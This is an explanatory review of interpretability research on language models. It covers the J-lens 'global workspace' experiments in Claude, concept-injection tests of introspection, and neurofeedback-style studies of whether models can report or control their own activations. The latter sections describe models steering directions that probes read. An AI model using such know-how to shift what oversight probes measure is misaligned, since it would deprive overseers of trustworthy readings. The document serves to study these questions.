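In another test, adapted from earlier work on introspection, researchers told the model in the prompt that a researcher might have injected a "thought" into its activations. They injected nothing, but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which was already near the top of the J-lens while the model was reading the question. A false report of an injected thought can therefore still reflect something in the model's state.

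The researchers then added J-lens vectors for 100 different concepts, one at a time, while the model read the question. The model named the added concept in most trials. For example, adding the vector for "lightning" made it say "lightning" when describing the thought but not elsewhere in its reply. The J-space part of a concept vector worked almost as well as the J-lens vector, while the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

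These reports depend on a small number of attention heads that carry J-space information between positions. In the relevant layers, switching off the 1% of heads that did this best reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Losing the best heads affected ordinary text prediction far less, changing the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

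### Replacing the unspoken step

Two-step questions are a better test, because the model uses the intermediate answer without saying it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped this intermediate answer for "ant", the final answer changed from 8 to 6. Earlier studies of bridge entities lacked this direct test. On 50 such questions, the final answer changed to match the new entity in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

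There is a simpler explanation for why the swap worked: the vector for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate entity took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses the entity before it has the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude. But in some prompts that Nanda tried on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the simpler explanation remains possible there.

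Gurnee and colleagues then represented each entity without using the lens, as the average activation over prompts that implied the entity in different ways, minus the average over all entities. The J-space part held 10% to 15% of the variance of these vectors. On 90 questions, the swaps had these results:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that matched the new entity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
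| J-space part of the averages | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder had an effect by itself, but most of that effect depended on later changes in the J-space. Later layers probably identified the new entity from the remainder and wrote it into the J-space, where the next step could read it. When the researchers prevented this, the two parts of the activation pointed to different entities, and the answer rarely followed the remainder. This is stronger evidence than the naming experiment, because the model never had to output the swapped entity.

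A shared representation should also work for many different questions. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of question, such as "the capital of France is". The answer matched the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens, so the model may have represented those items in another form.

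The swap result shows that different computations can read the same format, which doesn't require a single copy of "France". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude kept a separate copy for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the swap edits every position and several layers, so it could change many copies at once.

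### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, in a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing it might simply have blocked the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

On a broader set of 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well after the edit as before it on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It did much worse than the unedited Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions, analogies, a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets and two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic tasks.

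Another difference between the two groups is that the answer in the unaffected tasks is a label or something already in the prompt, while the affected tasks require the model to produce new words. Removing J-lens vectors may make those words harder to find, since sparing likely next tokens doesn't protect words the model will need later. The trivia result fits this explanation better than it fits the claim in Anthropic's summary that Claude recalls simple facts without the J-space.

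Results on maths problems provide some evidence for the researchers' explanation. The removal reduced the model's performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, even though writing out the reasoning takes more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

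### Objections to the lens

J-lens vectors are directions that affect what the model says, so some of their special properties may come from how the researchers selected them. One such property is that the next MLP block amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Butlin and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who study AI consciousness, point out that we should expect the lens to find influential directions, even if each works in its own way.

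This objection doesn't explain everything. If the vectors only had a strong effect on the output, swapping Spanish for French should have disturbed the Spanish continuation as well. Their definition also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them for steps it leaves out of its output. Gurnee and colleagues report that training a model only on what it would say if asked to reflect also changed its behaviour when it wasn't asked to reflect.

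Each J-lens vector also stands for only one token, but many concepts need several, so the lens may show only a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail". The researchers therefore tried a *template lens*, which derives a vector for a whole word from passages written to lead up to it. Swapping the template-lens vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. On two-step questions, the J-lens got much worse as the unspoken word grew longer, while the template lens did not. However, the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the final answer too early.

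The remainder may therefore contain information that the model can report but that has no single-token name. Like a failed probe, an empty J-lens reading is weak evidence that the information is absent. The lens also lists words without showing how they are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess the connection.

Some of the samples are small. Even if all eight language passages had given the predicted result, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 63% to 100%. For eleven passages, it would start at 72%. This uncertainty matters little for the contrast between the tasks, which was close to all or nothing. A bigger concern is that Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks where the difference between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear. They say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Until they can, calling a task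 "automatic" partly restates the finding that the edit didn't affect it.

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they don't seem to be specific to Claude, but Nanda doubts that every detail will hold in other models. Nanda also calls the J-lens a noisy approximation and expects the noise to matter more for edits than for readings. Removing a J-lens vector may remove only part of a concept, and adding one may also add something unrelated.

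### The comparison with the brain

Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialized systems that work mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, consider the J-space a close parallel to this workspace. The model can report the J-space's contents and use them in many computations, but routine processing mostly doesn't use them.

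Gurnee and colleagues also describe important differences between the brain and the model. In the brain, signals travel in loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer's layers run once for each token. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialized neurons, but the J-space consists of directions in the same activations that hold everything else. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They take no position on whether the model has any subjective experience.

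Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing step by which information enters the brain's workspace. In response, the researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. This change came at the depth where J-lens readings begin to make sense, although the measurement didn't use the J-lens.

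The two neuroscientists also questioned the size of the workspace, since 25 active J-lens vectors seemed too many when people can hold only three or four items in mind. But several vectors often belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Another experiment used a test of people's conscious control, in which they must avoid an obvious response. The model read a sentence that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected how well the model named the country described. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France". How much the model relies on the J-space therefore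 depends on the task and the layer, even for a single concept.

Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude can report and flexibly use a set of representations. They are less sure that these form a single system in which items compete for limited space and influence what enters next. For instance, Claude might use separate mechanisms to access representations for arithmetic and for creative writing. The attention heads that carry J-space information are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the published scores are averages, so each head may carry only part of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues would find heads that carry most of it accurately more convincing.

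## Injected concepts: whether a model notices a change inside itself

When researchers added the J-lens vector for a word to Claude's activations, Claude could usually name the word. That test was based on an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) injected concepts into nine Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. Asking a model about its thoughts isn't enough to show whether it has access to them, because it could imitate the many descriptions of introspection in its training data. After injecting a concept, the researcher knows one fact about the model's internal state and can check the model's answer against it.

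### Lindsey's protocol

The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. This gives a concept vector for bread.
2. Give the model a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials.
3. In the injection trials, add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
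4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Another language model scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector also makes the model talk about the concept, so the model could infer the injection from its own words. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

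Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 performed similarly, and the other models did worse. None of these nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, often raised false alarms, and none succeeded more often than it raised them. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms.

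In some failed trials, the model used information from the injected vector in its reply but did not report detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also tested whether injections make the model say yes regardless of the question. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have claimed a detection so that it could talk about the concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

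### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
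- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers a fact about its state before reporting it, instead of translating the state directly into words.

Reportable information requires only accuracy and grounding. The fourth criterion is harder to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything about its state. Asking whether it has an unexpected thought is a better test, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this evidence as indirect and did not identify a metacognitive representation inside the model.

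### Disowning a word

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to the model. Lindsey asked it to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say this word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the tokens of the original sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Lindsey also tried vectors for other words, to check that the effect depended on a match with the forced word. Adding the matching vector only after the forced word did not have a similar effect, so the model's judgement depends partly on its activations from before the answer.

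Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier intention. But Lindsey added the vector where the model read the sentence, so it may have made "bread" seem like a natural response to that sentence. The model could then have judged how well the word fitted without consulting any record of a plan. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between working out the answer again from the text and looking up a stored intention. Adding the vector worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model, earlier than in the detection experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

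### Detection in open models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 64 layers while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought. The only remaining traces of the injection were in the stored activations for the earlier text, which attention heads can still read.

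With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

However, the model did not need an accurate explanation. When the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", its accuracies with and without an injection averaged 68% even with no document, and 84% when the researchers added meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

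Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens. In Qwen, "yes" began to stand out at around layer 48. After an injection, its probability came close to 100% at around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The information was therefore decodable late in the model even when the model answered "no".

Injections may also affect answers to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that in open models they raised the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no change on factual questions with clear answers. But on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, it shifted more on these questions than on the question about injections. Injections may therefore have more effect when the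 model is unsure of the answer.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

In Lindsey's experiment, a success required both detecting the injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored these separately for 821 concepts in two large open models. The table shows how the rates varied with the layer of the injection:

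| Model | Claimed a detection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates exclude garbled and irrelevant replies. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 30 extends to about 12%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They attribute correct names to the vector's ordinary effect of making the model talk about the concept.

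Three other results support this. When the researchers stopped adding the vector at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less often, at least when the injection was in a later layer. Putting the concept word in the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its replies, while its correct guesses came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

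The models' claims of detection are not entirely reliable either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this was less of a problem, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rate at the same settings, so a tendency to accept strange claims probably explains some of the detections but not all.

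Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept when they gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts. Under the most favourable prompt, the scores for the nine numbers, read at a late layer, contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept they had injected. The scores usually pointed to the right number for "programming" and "death" but never for "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree with Lederman and Mahowald that this shows the effects of the vector persist, not that the model recognizes them as an injection.

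### A default answer of no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection changes the answer in Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLP blocks and break each block's computation into interpretable features. They found a two-stage circuit in which some features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. In the layers soon after an injection, other features, called evidence carriers, respond to changes in many directions and suppress the gates. Naming the concept relies on later and largely separate parts of the model, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

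Training a model as an assistant seems to create this circuit, since base models lacked it. According to Macar, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, can teach the model to detect injections, but training the model to imitate example answers does not.

The same kind of training may also make models reluctant to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the directions associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%, according to figures cited by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. A lower threshold for answering "yes" could explain the whole change. Suppose the model's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one with an injection and one without. Given rates of 63.8% and 7.3%, the averages of the curves would be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold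 until detection fell to 10.8% would reduce false alarms to about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. This bias towards "no" would be the opposite of the bias in the model that answered YES to every logic problem.

The informative document had a different effect on Qwen. With the document, Qwen detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. Under the same assumptions, a threshold strict enough to give 0.2% false alarms would still have detected about 23% of injections. Without the document, Qwen detected 0.3%, so the document must also have changed how well the final scores separated the two cases.

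### Could the models be detecting any irregularity?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something about the trial is odd, even if it couldn't tell a change in its activations from strange text. To test this, they added a third condition in which they changed only the prompt, using sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi".

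They first let models answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and raised few false alarms, as Claude had. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in either case.

The researchers then explained all three conditions and asked the models to choose among an injected thought, an altered prompt and no intervention. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injected thought". Gemma mostly chose "no intervention", and Qwen rarely reported any intervention. None of the three models reliably distinguished injected thoughts from altered prompts. With different wording, Llama labelled injected thoughts as altered prompts about as often as it labelled them correctly.

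Singh and colleagues accept that success in the original test shows access to something an outside observer can't see, because the text is the same with and without an injection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a separate process whose subject is the model's own processing. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also bases its answer on its activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They think no behavioural test, including the three-way version, can establish by itself that a model has this separate process.

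The failures in the three-way test are hard to interpret because the models also mislabelled the altered prompts. A model doesn't need introspection to recognize those, since the odd sentences are in the text it reads. The models may therefore have struggled with the instructions or favoured one answer, in which case the test is weak evidence about what they can detect internally.

The injection layer is another problem. Singh and colleagues chose the settings at which each model was most often correct, which in the main results meant injecting in layers 2 to 8. A vector added at layer 2 of an 80-layer model enters almost where the words do, so nearly all later processing treats it much like an unusual input. Injections two-thirds of the way through the model, as in Lindsey's experiment, might be easier to distinguish from text. Singh and colleagues searched later layers but report three-way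 results only for the best settings, and they had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

In an experiment that bears on the objection, Lindsey had the model read a sentence while he injected an unrelated word at the same tokens. The model could repeat the sentence exactly when asked to, and could name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about. Every Claude model tested did both well above chance, so the injected concept doesn't simply replace the text. However, the model could tell from each question whether to retrieve the sentence or the injected word, so it never had to work out where a concept came from.

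### What the mechanistic studies add

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test to address this objection. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of the words or change nothing, and the model must give the label of the altered position or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model can't draw on words it has already written.

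They also ran two controls. In one, they added random vectors of the same size. In the other, they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the word for a concept. With the digits 0 to 9 as labels, the results were:

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, concept vector | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| "None" when nothing had changed | 96.7% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
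| Right position, random vector | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Position of the replaced word | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

Other labels gave less consistent results. With the digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that affect these answers. The 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position it reports. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model reported the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model reported positions much less often, even though the router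 heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have this information near its output without reporting it.

The random vectors show that a large change alone isn't enough to trigger a report, which counts against the broadest form of Singh and colleagues' objection. But the comparison favours the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best, while they used every random vector they drew. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. A fairer control would screen random vectors in the same way or include unscreened concepts.

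Replacing a word isn't a good test of the objection either, because the ten words are already unrelated and another unrelated word doesn't stand out. This control shows that the model doesn't simply pick out a concept's word when it appears in the list, but not that the model can distinguish altered activations from strange text.

Zou and colleagues also added the vectors very early, at the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, and made them very strong, with lengths three to six times those of the original activations. At the altered position, the later layers may therefore receive input much like that from a nonexistent word. The separate heads for "whether" and "where" don't rule this out, because a model detecting a spelling mistake would also need to determine whether there is one and where it is.

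Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can itself be introspective, if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it without translating it directly into an answer. This is partly a disagreement about what "introspective" means. The experimental question is whether the circuits that respond to injections respond equally to irregular text, and neither Zou and colleagues nor Macar and colleagues settle it. Researchers could test this by measuring the gates in the three conditions that Singh and colleagues used. A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests that the models can't tell what kind of change has occurred. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning as when the prompt correctly described an injection.

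The random-vector result is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection doesn't depend on content. A detector may respond only to certain directions without passing on any information about which of them changed, just as a smoke alarm can respond to smoke but not steam without indicating what is burning.

### From injected vectors to ordinary information

A probe usually looks for information that the model computed itself, such as the sum of two numbers or the danger in a medical message. An injected concept is unrelated to the surrounding text, so a mechanism that detects anything unusual for the context could find it. The same mechanism could be useless for reporting information that fits the context, such as the drug interaction that the medical model overlooks.

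The choice of vectors also limits what injection experiments can show. Lindsey took his vectors from moments when the model was about to talk about a concept, so they probably contain much that the model can easily put into words. In the J-space experiments, the parts of concept vectors outside the J-space rarely led to correct reports, but a probe may depend on those parts.

Zou and colleagues' results suggest why some directions are easier for models to report. Compared with concepts that models located badly, the concepts they located well caused changes in the gate heads' keys that were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the heads' queries picked up those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends partly on how well the change aligns with what particular heads read. A probe might decode a poorly aligned direction perfectly even if that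 direction has no effect on the model's report.

When a model doesn't report an injection, that is equally limited evidence about whether it can detect one, because changing the prompt or removing refusal directions can reveal an ability that doesn't show in its ordinary answers. Researchers have also trained models to detect injections, but this training may create the ability rather than reveal an existing one.

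The experiment with disowned words comes closer to testing information the model ordinarily has. The model rejects the forced word without any injection, and researchers inject a concept only to find out what that judgement depends on. They could test a fact that a probe decodes in the same way, by changing the model's representation of the fact and checking whether the model's report changes to match.

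## Labels taken from the model's own activations: a direct test of access

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its own activations by turning them into labels and asking the model to predict them. Injection experiments instead test whether a model detects something a researcher has added. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the label test from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it. They conclude that models can report and control some of their own activations. Critics reply that a model may be able to work out the labels from the text alone.

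### From activation to label

The experiment uses short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour:

1. Run the model on a sentence and average the residual stream at one layer over all the sentence's tokens, which gives a vector h.
2. Choose a direction w and compute the value a = w·h.
3. Label the sentence 1 if a is above the median for that direction, and 0 otherwise.
4. Show the model many labelled sentences, then a new one, and check whether it gives "0" or "1" the higher score.

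The prompt describes the label only as a score of the activation of the model's "brain". For example, suppose that activations have two numbers and that the median is 1.5 for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 1.0 for the direction (0.8, −0.6):

| Sentence | h | Value on (0.6, 0.8) | Label | Value on (0.8, −0.6) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I told my baby I loved her | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
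| I told my baby I hated her | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| I fed my neighbour's cat | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The model never receives the vectors or the direction, so it has to infer from the examples what determines the labels. Here the first direction separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and the second separates sentences about a baby from the one about a cat. A reader could learn either rule without knowing anything about the activations.

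### Which directions the model could learn

Li and colleagues used the direction of a probe trained to predict whether the behaviour was acceptable. They also used principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of the components barely aligned with the probe's direction and had no clear meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels more accurately when given more examples. Its accuracy rose fastest and highest for labels based on the probe's direction, and it was higher for early principal components than for late ones. A linear classifier with full access to the activations predicted the labels much better than the model did. Li and colleagues infer that the model can report only a small part of what its activations contain, and they call this part its "metacognitive space".

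The researchers estimate the size of this space with a second task, in which the model has to control its activations. After the labelled examples, they prompt the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. In the *explicit* version, the model writes its own sentence. In the *implicit* version, the researchers replace its reply with a sentence from the dataset and measure the activations on that sentence. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the average values for the two labels, in standard deviations.

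The instruction had the largest effect on the probe's direction and affected early components more than late ones. Effects were much smaller in the implicit version. Li and colleagues then divided the effect on the target component by the average effect on all components. This ratio was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they estimated that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the model's full activations.

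This is a rough estimate, since they tested only seven components and none between 32 and 128. It also measures control, and a model might be able to report a value it can't control. Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did, which is evidence against control of a specific target. The instruction may instead change something broad, such as the moral tone of the planned reply, which shifts many directions at once.

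### Predicting the labels from the text

Singh and colleagues tested whether predicting the labels requires any access to activations. For the principal components, they trained linear probes on the model's input vectors, which are fixed for each token and contain no information about context. Given the same number of examples as the model, these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it used anything beyond the words, though this result doesn't prove that it relied on the words alone.

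For the probe's direction, they randomly shuffled the acceptable and unacceptable labels before training the probe. Every sentence still has a value along the new probe's direction, but that direction no longer tracks morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

The model may have failed on shuffled labels because it could not discover which value they track, even if it had access to that value. An arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions is difficult to learn from at most 499 examples, even for a learner that can see every activation. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with more examples on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and that model also did poorly. A linear classifier trained on the activations with the same examples would show how much of the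 failure is due to the difficulty of learning.

The result is also compatible with a small metacognitive space, because an arbitrary direction would probably lie mostly outside it. Both groups find that models do worse on directions without a clear meaning, although Li and colleagues still report substantial accuracy on the principal components. The two groups disagree about whether success is evidence of access, and the results from input-only probes support Singh and colleagues' view. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals any metacognitive ability that ordinary learning from examples in a prompt doesn't reveal.

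### Belief dominance

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for a quantity that would be harder to guess from the text. They asked questions that came with a false claim, such as that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, which is a Nissan. The model reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers applied Patchscopes to its states during this reasoning and recorded whether the resulting descriptions mentioned "Nissan" or "Fiat". The *belief dominance* of an answer b over a piece of reasoning g is the share of states that yield it:

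BD(g,b) = (1/(|g|·L)) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ψ(h<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if a description of the state at token i and layer ℓ mentions b, and 0 otherwise. If the descriptions of 30 out of 100 states mention "Fiat", its dominance is 0.3. A "belief" in this sense is any representation that may guide the answer, whether or not the model treats it as true. The difference between the two dominance scores predicted the model's final choice in 90% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the logit lens.

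The researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high. They showed the model 30 labelled questions and asked for the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues replied with probes that saw only the input vectors for two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing among equally common labels gives 33:

| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
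|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all test questions | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Model, labels equally common | 47 | 39 | 45 | 41 |
| Probe on two names, labels equally common | 49 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

Llama's best result fell from 54% to 39% when the labels were equally common in the test. The probes matched or beat the models in every column, although they never saw the claim or its source. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes detect simple properties, such as how often a name appears in text.

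However, the comparison favours the probes, because they trained on 450 cases while the models saw only 30. The cases also came from a set of 900, with three versions of each of 300 questions. If the random split didn't keep the versions together, about three-quarters of the test cases had another version in the training data with the same two names, and a probe could have memorized their labels. The models couldn't have done this, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the names in their examples separate from those in the test. The labels are probably predictable from the names, but the probe results don't show how well a model could predict them from 30 examples.

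Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also had each model predict labels taken from the other model. Both models predicted their own labels better, which is consistent with their having access to their own states. But the test used only 356 questions, chosen because their scores were far from zero in Gemma and close to zero in Llama. A model could therefore do better on its own labels merely because it tends to answer in the range where those labels fall.

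### Changing the state while the text stays fixed

A stronger test is to change the model's state without changing the text. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a hidden state from which they could decode the false answer and added it to the model's activations while the model read the question. Gemma then predicted high dominance for the false answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and Llama did so in 24%, up from 7%. Both models predicted lower dominance for the true answer. On average, the predicted label moved by 0.52 in the expected direction on the three-point scale, compared with 0.09 when the added state encoded an unrelated name.

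The predictions therefore depend on the model's internal representation of the answer. But a model that estimated the label from the names would also have to represent those names internally, so strengthening "Fiat" would change its estimate just as mentioning Fiat more prominently might. Singh and colleagues make this objection, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the added content could explain the result. They also point out that they chose the added state with the same decoding method that defines the labels.

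The prediction task also has a timing problem. The labels describe states that arose while the model reasoned in an earlier run, but the model gives its label immediately after the question, when those states don't exist in the current run. At best, it can forecast them. Li and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the model processes the sentence just before it gives the label.

Another experiment tested whether Llama monitors conflict between the two answers. When prompted to trust the user, Llama adopted the false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When prompted to trust its own knowledge, the rates were 11% and 7%. But the conflict score is also low when only the true answer is decodable, and a model in that state would naturally ignore the user's claim. That could explain the larger change without any monitoring, and the smaller change is only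 four percentage points.

### Could an observer infer the target?

The control task has the same weakness as the reporting task. If the sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, a model can imitate label 1 by writing about a kind act. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that the implicit version doesn't remove this problem, because the model may have planned a kind sentence before the researchers replaced its reply, and traces of the plan may remain in its activations. They therefore require *strict privileged access*, which means that the model can reliably recover the target from its internal states but an observer who sees only its input and output can't.

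In the experiment, the model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns and tries to maximize a score between 0 and 100. The score comes from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the prompt doesn't reveal this. In one condition, for example, a more positive reading from the sentiment probe gives a higher score, and in another the scale is reversed. An observer can't tell from the conversation which property earns points.

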